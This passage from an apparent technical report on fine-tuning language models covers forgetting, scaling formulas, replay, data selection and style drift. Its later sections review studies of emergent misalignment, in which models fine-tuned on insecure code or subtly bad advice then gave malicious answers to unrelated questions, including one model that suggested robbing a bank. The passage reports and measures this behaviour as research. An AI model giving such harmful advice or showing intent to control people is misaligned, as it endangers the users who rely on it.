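A programmer using the model can't tell from ordinary requests whether an ability is suppressed or erased, because both lead to bad answers. The difference matters when fixing the model. A better prompt or a few examples may restore a suppressed ability, while an erased one has to be trained again on the original kind of data.

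### Narrow data that helps

Fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes improves general scores. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three models for one epoch on either maths problems or programming exercises and tested them on five general benchmarks. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The higher learning rate was 0.00002 and the lower one 0.000005.

| Training | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | TriviaQA (facts) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | Average |
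|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 52.9 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 |
| Maths, higher rate | 54.3 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 22.7 |
| Maths, lower rate | 65.7 | 42.9 | 61.8 | 78.7 | 71.8 | 64.2 |
| Code, higher rate | 65.3 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 85.5 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
| Code, lower rate | 68.1 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

At the higher learning rate, fine-tuning on maths lowered the score by 46 points, while fine-tuning on code barely lowered it. At the lower rate, fine-tuning on maths lowered the score by 4.7 points and fine-tuning on code raised it by 2.6.

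All of that gain came from the reasoning puzzles, which rose by 13.6 points, while the other four scores combined fell slightly. Code training also raised the other two models' puzzle scores by about 4 points each. The programming exercises may have improved the models' step-by-step problem solving, or they may have taught the models to format their answers so that the test could parse them. Averages cannot separate these explanations, and without counts of flips it is unclear how many questions the models stopped answering correctly.

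The worst maths results are similarly ambiguous. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions and about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options. Llama scored 8.8% and 12.2%. Ignorance alone does not explain scores that far below chance, so the model must often have given answers the test could not accept, and its real loss of ability was probably much smaller than 46 points.

How much a model forgets depends on the base model as well as the data. At the lower learning rate, training on Zheng and colleagues' maths data lowered a Mistral model's average score by 14.6 points but raised a Qwen model's by 0.4. The maths dataset is also larger than the code dataset, with about 395,000 examples in its published form compared with 110,000, so one epoch of maths involves more training.

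Han and colleagues found the opposite order for maths and code. In all three models they compared, fine-tuning on code raised loss on other text more than fine-tuning on maths did, and fine-tuning on Korean raised it most. For the smallest Pythia model in that comparison, with 410 million weights, the rises were 0.04 for maths, 0.08 for code and 0.66 for Korean. A rise of 0.66 means the model gives a typical correct next token about half the probability it did before.

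They explain the order by how much vocabulary the new data leaves out. They measure this as the share of positions in the old text where the true next token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, the share was 34% with maths, 56% with code and 63% with Korean. A company can calculate this share before training with only the new data, a sample of the general text it cares about, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The measure is only a rough guide. It ranked the datasets correctly within each model, but there were only three, and the learning rates and test texts were not always the same. It also did not predict how much one model would forget compared with another.

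Whether the data is code or maths therefore does little to determine how much a model forgets. Zheng and colleagues used programming exercises that pair a request with a response, so the model was still being trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues trained on code as plain text. Nvidia's code-reasoning models were also trained on requests and answers, but the range was so narrow that they began answering exam questions in Python. Narrow data seems to do least harm when it uses ordinary vocabulary and requires varied kinds of answers, and it can help when it exercises a skill that other tasks need.

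Raw files from a private repository meet few of those conditions, which may be part of the reason the WeChat models lost so much on Python. A company that sees a similar loss could add two or three solved Python problems to the prompt and rerun the test. If the score recovered, the model could still write Python but did so less reliably with the usual prompt.

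## Dataset size and closeness to what the model already knows

Each addition to a fine-tuning dataset tends to improve the model less in the target domain than the one before, while the model can keep forgetting more of what it already knew. Bethune and colleagues at Apple ran enough experiments to fit a formula to each effect. The constants in these formulas vary widely between kinds of text, partly because some kinds are much closer than others to what the model saw in pretraining.

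### Two formulas from 1,500 runs

The team pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 12 kinds of text, such as GitHub code, Enron emails and Wikipedia articles. For each kind, they used five dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five amounts of replay (pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data): none, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. That makes 125 runs for each kind of text. Every result comes from the saved copy of the model with the lowest loss on held-out examples of the same kind of text.

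The first formula predicts that lowest slice loss:

slice loss = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of unique tokens in the fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The fraction is the part of the loss that can still fall, and α and β set how quickly it falls as the model and dataset grow.

The second formula predicts the loss on general text after fine-tuning:

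general loss = loss before fine-tuning + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is now in the numerator, so more data means more forgetting. The share of replay, p, is written as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. A, α, β and E have different values in the two formulas, and each kind of text has its own set of values.

### GitHub code as a worked example

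For GitHub code, the constants in the slice formula are A = 84.55, α = 0.14, β = 0.12 and E = 0.79. With a model of 334 million weights and 3 million tokens of code, 334 million to the power 0.14 is 15.6, and 3 million to the power 0.12 is 5.99. Dividing A by both numbers gives 0.90, and adding E gives a slice loss of 1.69.

In the forgetting formula, A = 85, α = 0.61, β = 0.33, B = 1,512 and E = 0.05. Without replay, the fraction is 85 × 137 / 158,000, or 0.07, and adding E gives a rise of 0.12 in the general loss. The table repeats the calculation for other dataset sizes and for 1% replay.

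| Unique tokens of code | Slice loss | Rise in general loss, no replay | Rise in general loss, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 million | 1.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 30 million | 1.48 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the slice loss by 0.29 and the second by a little over 0.2. Without replay, the first increase adds 0.04 to the general loss and the second adds 0.08. A total rise of 0.21 in general loss means the model assigns a typical correct token of general text about 19% less probability than before. The WeChat models' gains flattened similarly, with a quarter of the files providing about three-quarters of the improvement.

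The trends in the table are more reliable than the exact values. The paper gives its exponents to two decimal places, and rounding alone could change either fraction by about a fifth. The slice formula does not give the specialisation gain, because it predicts an infinite loss with no data, rather than the base model's loss. To calculate that gain, a company would have to measure the base model's loss on its own code separately.

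### What 1% replay does

At 3 million tokens of GitHub code, 1% replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model 16 times larger. The fraction falls from 0.07 to 0.01, which removes about four-fifths of the forgetting that depends on the data. Raising replay to 5% hardly helps, because nearly all of the remaining rise is the constant E.

Bethune and colleagues attribute that constant to the learning rate, which had fallen to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning used a constant rate of a thirtieth of the peak. Raising the rate again undoes some of the progress made as it fell, so the general loss would rise slightly even if the model trained only on more pretraining text. A different schedule would probably change the constant.

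Replay at this level needs little text. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its lowest held-out loss after about 1,800 steps, when it had trained on about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. Longer runs need more varied replay text. When the researchers trained their smallest model on a large set of scientific papers with few replay tokens, the replay text was repeated so often that the model overfitted to it as well.

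Replay barely changed the slice loss in most runs, and sometimes improved it when slice data was scarce. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured that improvement using models with 150 million weights and only 4 million tokens of slice data. They calculated that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.09 times as much slice data to match the result with replay for code, 1.49 times as much for maths and 1.87 times as much for instructions. In the Apple formula, 9% more GitHub code lowers the slice loss by only about 0.01, so the two studies roughly agree about code.

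Replay also helped larger models. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. Both tasks are probably rare in Llama's earlier training data.

### Why more data caused more forgetting

Bethune and colleagues put D in the numerator because held-out loss reaches its lowest point later with a larger dataset, by which time the model has moved further from the base model. They also suggest that memorising a larger training set uses capacity that previously held general knowledge. They cannot separate the two explanations with their experimental design, because the best fine-tuned models from larger datasets had usually trained for longer.

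Kopiczko and colleagues compared training runs of equal length on worked solutions. Training 128 times on 400 examples caused no more forgetting than training once on 51,200, as would be expected if the length of training causes most of the forgetting. The comparison does not cleanly test the capacity explanation, because the model memorised the small dataset almost perfectly and the large one hardly at all.

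A company that doubles both its dataset and its training steps should therefore expect more forgetting. If it doubles the dataset but keeps the same number of steps, forgetting may stay about the same, but the model can improve less than it could have because it sees each example fewer times.

### Model size, and other limits of the formulas

For 3 million tokens of GitHub code without replay, the formula gives a rise in general loss of 0.31 for the smallest Apple model, 0.12 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a larger model can learn the new material while retaining more of its earlier training. But the larger models had also trained on more text, from about 5 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest, so the formula's N combines the effects of model size and the amount of pretraining.

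*CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting when it pooled models from several families. Smaller models forgot more on certain abilities, but the kind of further training, the data and the ability tested mattered more overall. The Apple result holds within one family of models trained by one recipe, so it does not show that a 14-billion-weight model from one company will forget less than a 7-billion-weight model from another.

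The formulas predicted the results of larger runs from smaller ones. The researchers refitted them using models of up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 million and 30 million tokens. The average error was 2.01% for slice loss and 0.83% for general loss. These are percentages of the whole loss, so the errors are larger as a share of the rise in general loss or the fall in slice loss. If the general loss is 3, an error of 0.83% is about 0.025, which is a fifth of a rise of 0.12.

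That accuracy is still useful for deciding whether a large run is worthwhile. With 3 million tokens, the middle-sized model reached its best point in under 30 minutes on four GPUs, while the largest runs took up to seven hours on eight. But no model in the study had more than 1.27 billion weights, and many models that companies fine-tune are several times larger.

The Apple team also fitted both formulas to losses alone, so the formulas cannot predict which abilities would decline or whether the model's answers would get worse.

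### Mathematics and Wikipedia

DM Mathematics is a set of computer-generated maths questions and answers, and ordinary web text contains little like it. Wikipedia is much closer to the Apple models' pretraining data. The table uses the two sets of constants for the 334-million-weight model, without replay.

| Unique tokens | Maths: slice loss | Maths: rise in general loss | Wikipedia: slice loss | Wikipedia: rise in general loss |
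|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 2.44 | 0.08 |
| 3 million | 1.17 | 0.20 | 2.36 | 0.08 |
| 30 million | 1.07 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 0.09 |

The two kinds of text are better compared by how fast their slice losses fall than by the losses themselves, because generated maths questions follow strict patterns and are easier to predict than encyclopaedia articles. Using a hundred times as much data removes 58% of the reducible part of the maths loss (the fraction in the formula), but only 9% for Wikipedia. Moving from the smallest model to the largest removes 19% for maths and 36% for Wikipedia. More data therefore improves the maths more than a larger and better-pretrained model does, while the reverse is true for Wikipedia.

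A likely reason is that the base model has already learned how encyclopaedia articles are written. Much of what it still gets wrong is particular names, dates and facts, and learning those from one article helps little with the next. The maths questions share rules and layouts, so the model can learn more from them that carries over to new questions. Learning these rules and layouts also moves the model further from ordinary prose. Replay helps most with the maths data. With 30 million tokens, 1% replay cuts the rise in general loss from 0.43 to 0.07 for maths, and from 0.09 to 0.07 for Wikipedia.

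Closeness does not always affect learning and forgetting in the same way. For PG19, a collection of books published before 1919, the same formulas show that going from 300,000 to 30 million tokens lowers the slice loss only from 2.97 to 2.82, a small drop similar to Wikipedia's. But the increase in general loss grows from 0.07 to 0.17. More fine-tuning data can therefore make a company's model forget more even when it barely helps on the slice.

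### Earlier attempts to measure transfer

The idea of measuring closeness through scaling laws predates the Apple study. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much Python code pretraining on English text could replace. Their "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. They fitted it with

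effective data transferred = k × F^α × N^β,

where F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is again the number of weights. After pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In their example, a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters did as well as if it had trained from scratch on about 1,000 times as much Python. The fitted formula gives closer to 500 times, so it is only a rough guide to a single case. The multiplier shrinks as real Python becomes more plentiful, falling to less than a sixth of its value with each tenfold increase.

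Hernandez and colleagues treat a smaller α as a sign that the pretraining data is closer to the fine-tuning data. When they replaced half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000. For the same model and the same 300,000 characters, the formula gives nearly four times as much transferred data as it does with text-only pretraining.

Pretraining could also do harm, which the researchers call ossification. Very small models with plenty of Python data did better when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might have removed the effect. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that the researchers tested transfer only from English to Python and did not examine how the amount of pretraining affects it. The paper proposes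 measuring a "transfer gap", which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be with unlimited pretraining data.

The Apple team took the form of their slice formula from *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studied translation and summarisation with models of 1 billion to 16 billion weights. A formula that multiplied the effects of model size and data predicted new results slightly better than one that added them. A larger model usually helped more than a longer pretraining run. Extra fine-tuning data helped full fine-tuning more than LoRA, and raising LoRA's rank made little difference. The dataset size at which one method overtook another varied so much between tasks that the paper could not recommend a general threshold.

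### A thousand examples of something new or familiar

A small dataset can produce a large gain in a language the model hardly knows. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. The base model wrote no working programs for 100 open-ended tasks. After training on 1,158 examples, 76.2% of its programs ran without an error. Training on all 4,633 examples raised this to 84.2%, so a quarter of the data produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

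Although Form was new to the model, learning it only slightly reduced the model's performance on other tasks. Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and the model solved one fewer HumanEval problem. The Apple team's formulas for forgetting may not apply here, because the team changed every weight, while Chargeishvili used LoRA on a compressed version of the model.

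*RTLRepoCoder* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly large gain for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A code model with 6.7 billion weights was trained for one pass through 2,000 examples, each containing code from a repository and the next line to predict. Without retrieval, the share of lines it predicted exactly rose from 16.8% to 53.9%.

Part of that gain came from learning the task. The base model often wrote a comment or ended a module too soon instead of writing the next line of code. Another model built from the same family had already trained on Verilog, in the form of short descriptions paired with single modules, but it scored only 16.2% on this test, according to an earlier paper. Training on more Verilog apparently helped little until the model had learned what the test required.

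Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, tested the same model on familiar and unfamiliar material. The model takes a program as input and predicts a number, such as the memory the program will use. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the programs in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random.

The researchers took a model already trained on millions of programs and fine-tuned it on 1,024 more from a single language. It got worse in all nine languages they tried and on code for graphics processors. The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.51, and the Python score fell from 0.64 to 0.45. They then fine-tuned the model to predict how accurate neural networks would be after training, using about as many examples from ENAS and Amoeba, two families of network designs that made up only 0.08% of the earlier data. The score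 rose from 0.17 to 0.52 on ENAS and from 0.05 to 0.50 on Amoeba. Two design families with better initial scores gained less than 0.1 each.

Akhauri and colleagues suggest that forgetting caused the drops. But they tested each model on the language they had just fine-tuned it on, so by this report's definitions the damage was to the slice itself. A thousand programs may be a poorer sample of Python than the much larger collection the model had already learned from. The models were predicting numbers, and fine-tuning may affect code generation differently. Still, a company whose code looks like ordinary open-source Python has reason to test whether fine-tuning on a small dataset helps at all.

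### Variety and selection

The equal-sized comparisons at Apache showed that which code a model trains on can matter more than how much. The Form experiments show that the kinds of request in the data can also matter more than the number of examples. Chargeishvili trained one model on 2,465 calculations whose instructions specified exactly what to compute, and only 26.7% of the programs it wrote for the open-ended tasks ran. Another model trained on 2,316 examples from a mixed set that also included open-ended requests, tutorial programs, and questions and answers about the language. On the same tasks, 83.2% of its programs ran.

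The model trained on the narrower dataset did well on the kind of task it covered, getting 96.1% of 664 fully specified calculations exactly right, close to the 97.7% of the model trained on the full mixed set. It had also learned more Form than was clear from its open-ended score. On a later version of the open-ended test, adding a syntax guide to the prompt raised the share of its programs that ran from 29% to 62%.

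Chargeishvili checked the code in both datasets by running it, so correctness does not explain the gap between them. He credits the combination of checking and variety, but the evidence for checking is weaker because an earlier dataset of unchecked code reached 90.1% on the same measure with about 2,300 examples.

However, that measure counts only whether a program runs. When he compared outputs with the expected answers, the final model solved only 18.0% of the open-ended tasks that allowed this check, although 83.0% of its programs ran. Vague instructions account for some of the difference. Checked data might still make programs more correct, but the share of programs that run does not measure correctness.

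Removing examples can also improve a dataset. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, trained a model once on a full dataset and recorded the size of the gradient for each example. A small gradient suggests that the model already knows the material, and a very large one suggests that the example is confusing or wrong. They kept the examples with the most common gradient sizes and trained the original model on those. The table shows BLEU overlap scores for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

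| Training data | Medical questions | Legal questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Full dataset | 3.8 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| Random half | 3.5 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Selected half | 5.4 | 20.3 | 13.4 |

A random half did almost as well as the full dataset, while the selected half, and even a selected 5%, did better than the full dataset. The improvement was smaller on a second measure of overlap, where the legal score was 27.6 with the full dataset and 28.0 with the selected half.

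Liu and colleagues also found less forgetting with selected data. If the number of passes stayed the same, the smaller dataset meant fewer training steps, which could partly explain this result. A company still has to collect all the data, because the selection starts with a pass over the full dataset.

### Using the data before fine-tuning

An organisation that trains its own model can introduce its specialist data during pretraining, before fine-tuning. Baek, Maini and colleagues tested this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for others and so has a commercial interest in the question. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from a specialist dataset of 300 million tokens, repeated as needed. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist data until the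 loss on held-out data stopped falling.

Early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but the music model matched the ordinary model's best result with about 57% as much pretraining. The models also forgot less during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the specialist data and needed less adjustment. One had already trained on the music data 33 times, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the general text mixed in with the specialist examples, which kept the model from simply memorising them.

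With smaller datasets of 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, however, the advantage shrank as pretraining grew longer, and could turn into a disadvantage. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens is 200 million, so a 3-million-token dataset has to be repeated 67 times. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a share of 1%, worked better for the 30-million-token dataset, which the model then trained on about seven times. With the 3-million-token dataset, the model still made 67 passes and overfitted.

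Closeness also affected the value of early mixing. In a separate experiment on translation from English to Japanese, Baek and colleagues reduced the share of Japanese in the general pretraining text from 10% to 0.1%. The benefit of including translated examples early then rose from about 2% to 5%. Predicting the benefit for a new domain was harder. Five standard measures of similarity gave conflicting results for which of the three specialist datasets was closest to web text. Only an ordinary model's loss after fine-tuning put them in the right order, and a company can't know that loss in advance.

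Kotha and Liang found that using some of the slice data before the end of training helped for instructions and maths but not for code. Their best schedule that used replay and kept all the slice data until the end improved data efficiency by 2.06 times for instructions, 1.85 times for maths and 1.53 times for code. When schedules could also use some of that data earlier, the best improvements were 4.80, 2.49 and 1.53 times. Code was the furthest of the three from their general text, so distance alone does not determine whether early use will help.

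Most companies can't afford early mixing, because it requires pretraining a model. Baek and colleagues estimate that training and running a specialised 1-billion-weight model costs less than fine-tuning and running a 3-billion-weight one once the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use.

An option that may need less compute is to start fine-tuning from a copy of the model saved before the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Kotha and Liang found that one continuous schedule, with the rate falling only at the end, did as well as ordinary fine-tuning with 9.92 times as much code. Adding replay to ordinary fine-tuning was equivalent to having only 1.09 times as much code. They ask developers to release these earlier copies, along with the optimiser's saved state, so that others can continue training without a restart.

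## Style drift and wider changes in behaviour

A model with style drift can still do a task, but it does so in the style of its fine-tuning data. For example, Harmon and colleagues' code-reasoning models answered exam questions with Python programs. Measuring drift therefore requires assessing the form of the answers separately from their correctness.

Suppose a company's C++ functions all report failure by returning an error code instead of throwing exceptions. A model fine-tuned on this code saves reviewers work if it writes new C++ functions the same way. But if it also returns error codes in a Python script, where programmers expect exceptions, the script may keep running after a failure that nobody notices.

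### Measuring a change of manner

The simplest method is to count something, such as the words in an answer or the share of functions that begin with a comment. Counting it in the fine-tuning data, and in the two models' answers to the same prompts, shows how far fine-tuning has moved the model:

drift = (fine-tuned model − base model) / (fine-tuning data − base model).

Suppose 10% of the base model's functions begin with a comment, compared with 70% of the fine-tuned model's and 90% of those in the company's code. The drift is 0.75, because fine-tuning has closed 60 of the 80 percentage points between the base model and the company's code. Repeating the count on prompts unrelated to that code shows whether the commenting style has spread to work where it is unwanted.

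Authorship classifiers combine many counts of this kind. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) builds a profile of each author's style from features of their writing. Between 69.1% and 81.9% of new texts by the same people were closest to their own author's profile. The method therefore misplaces up to 31% of genuine texts, and would misplace perfect imitations just as often.

Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. If the base model gives token x a probability of p(x) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all tokens. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of "user_id" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "userId" from 0.3 to 0.8, with the remaining 0.1 unchanged. The divergence is 0.78. It would also be 0.78 if the two tokens were "<" and "<=", where the change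 could break the program. Researchers don't have to choose which features to track in advance, but like Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting, the divergence doesn't distinguish changes in style from changes in substance.

A model can also get a high style score by copying. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested imitation by prompting and found that one model sometimes reused the author's text despite an instruction not to.

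### Manner before substance

There are two reasons to expect a small dataset to change a model's style before it teaches much of substance. Training first picks up the patterns that many examples share, and nearly every example shares the style. Pretraining has also exposed the base model to most styles of writing, so fine-tuning only has to make one of them more likely, whereas it has to teach a missing fact from scratch. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this argument known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that training a model to be a good assistant mainly teaches it which output formats to use.

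*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an early test. At the time, developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights in the same way, then compared their answers with ChatGPT's. The last column compares ChatGPT with a second answer of its own, as a realistic ceiling.

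| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 20 million tokens, the tone had changed completely, and the correlation in answer length had risen about four-fifths of the way to its ceiling. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But scores for exam questions, coding and factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10.

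Part of that fall may be style drift, because the test counts only exact matches with short answers as correct and the model had learned to write like a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a conflict between the conversational data and the tests. When they trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the score rose from 17 to 22.

The apparent improvement in skill in the second result probably came mostly from training the model to state briefly facts it already contained, since 6,000 answers can cover only a small fraction of the questions such a test might include. The researchers similarly describe fine-tuning as a light way of extracting a model's existing knowledge.

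Small datasets have since produced much larger gains in problem solving. In Kopiczko and colleagues' maths experiments, training mostly drew out ability the model already had, since even solutions with wrong final answers helped. Chargeishvili's work on the programming language Form is better evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model something new, because his base model had written no working programs in the language.

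The distinction is blurred even there, because much of what the model learned was syntax, which is a matter of form but is also necessary for a program to run. One way to test whether fine-tuning taught an ability or elicited it is to give the base model a good prompt and many attempts. If the base model sometimes succeeds, fine-tuning may only have made an existing ability more reliable. If it never succeeds, fine-tuning probably added something the model lacked.

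### Models trained on one author's books

A single author's books are a good test of style, because readers can compare the model's prose with the original. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the models to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose.

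For comparison, 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitated the same authors in passages of up to 450 words. These writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In an earlier round, three unmodified models imitated a larger group of authors using a prompt with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the style.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned models' style among expert readers. This corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time, not eight times as often as the human one. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals (p/(1 − p))², where p is the share of choices that went to the AI. The table converts the paper's other odds ratios in the same way.

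| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment, reports the same reversal among expert readers.

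Fine-tuning also removed many of the stylistic features that mark text as AI-written. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the originals, so copying does not explain the result.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to write like novelists in general instead of like a chatbot. A model trained on other authors' books would have separated this effect from learning a particular author's style, as generic Java did for the Apache developers, but the experiment didn't include one. The two rounds also used different models and partly different authors. Every prompt described what should happen in the passage, so the models had to supply only the style, and a good 450-word passage doesn't show that they could plan a novel.

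The size of an author's collected works made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the model. The reported costs imply about 0.9 million to 11 million training tokens per author. But each model wrote only one passage for the test, so an unusually good or bad passage could hide a modest effect of size.

The study also doesn't show how little text would be enough. Its smallest training run used the equivalent of well over half a million words, which is many years of email for most people. Consistency may matter as well as quantity. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* suggests that authors who write the same way from one document to the next are easier to imitate, even if their style is not unusual. A programmer who follows a strict style guide would be an extreme case of such consistency.

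### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also change what a model recommends on subjects that are not in the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

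Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with a control in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on correct answers to the same requests. They tested both with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the model trained on insecure code became misaligned. Training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had a stronger effect than training on insecure code. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

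The code models may have scored lower partly because they often replied to ordinary questions with code, which the test did not count as misaligned. This unwanted style drift hid some of the change in behaviour.

Smaller open models can show the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. When the models were trained on good advice from the same fields, the highest rate was 0.42%, or one answer in 240. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on a broader set of 168 prompts, after training on medical, financial or sports advice.

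These percentages depend heavily on who or what marks the answers. The marker is usually another language model, which scores each answer from 0 to 100. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-marked the same answers using different versions of the marking model and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Large differences between models

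Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets with a single procedure. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour, the score is

(r after − r before) / (1 − r before),

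so a rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. The table gives each model's average over all the datasets. General skills are the average of three standard benchmarks.

| Model | Misalignment score | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in general skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
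| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8's design may have reduced the effect of training, because the LoRA matrices reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so the ranking could change with another seed.

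Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original cause of misalignment, now appears to have a fairly weak effect. On the eight questions that most studies use, the misalignment rate averaged zero across these models. The discrimination score still rose by 0.18, so a company that used only those questions would have missed the change.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a strong one, with consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both above 200 billion weights. Vetter and colleagues saw it in all four of their much smaller models, trained at ten times the learning rate that Domingues and colleagues used. Because the procedures differ so much, the percentages from one study are not a reliable basis for predicting the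 results of another.

### The amount of bad data

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% (4,500 examples). At 5%, internal activity linked to misalignment had already risen, although every answer still passed the test.

Because the total was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether 1,500 bad examples would have the same effect on their own or in a dataset ten times larger. The length of training probably matters too. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. As with forgetting, simply comparing small and large datasets would not separate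 the effect of dataset size from the effect of training length.

### Why a narrow dataset has broad effects

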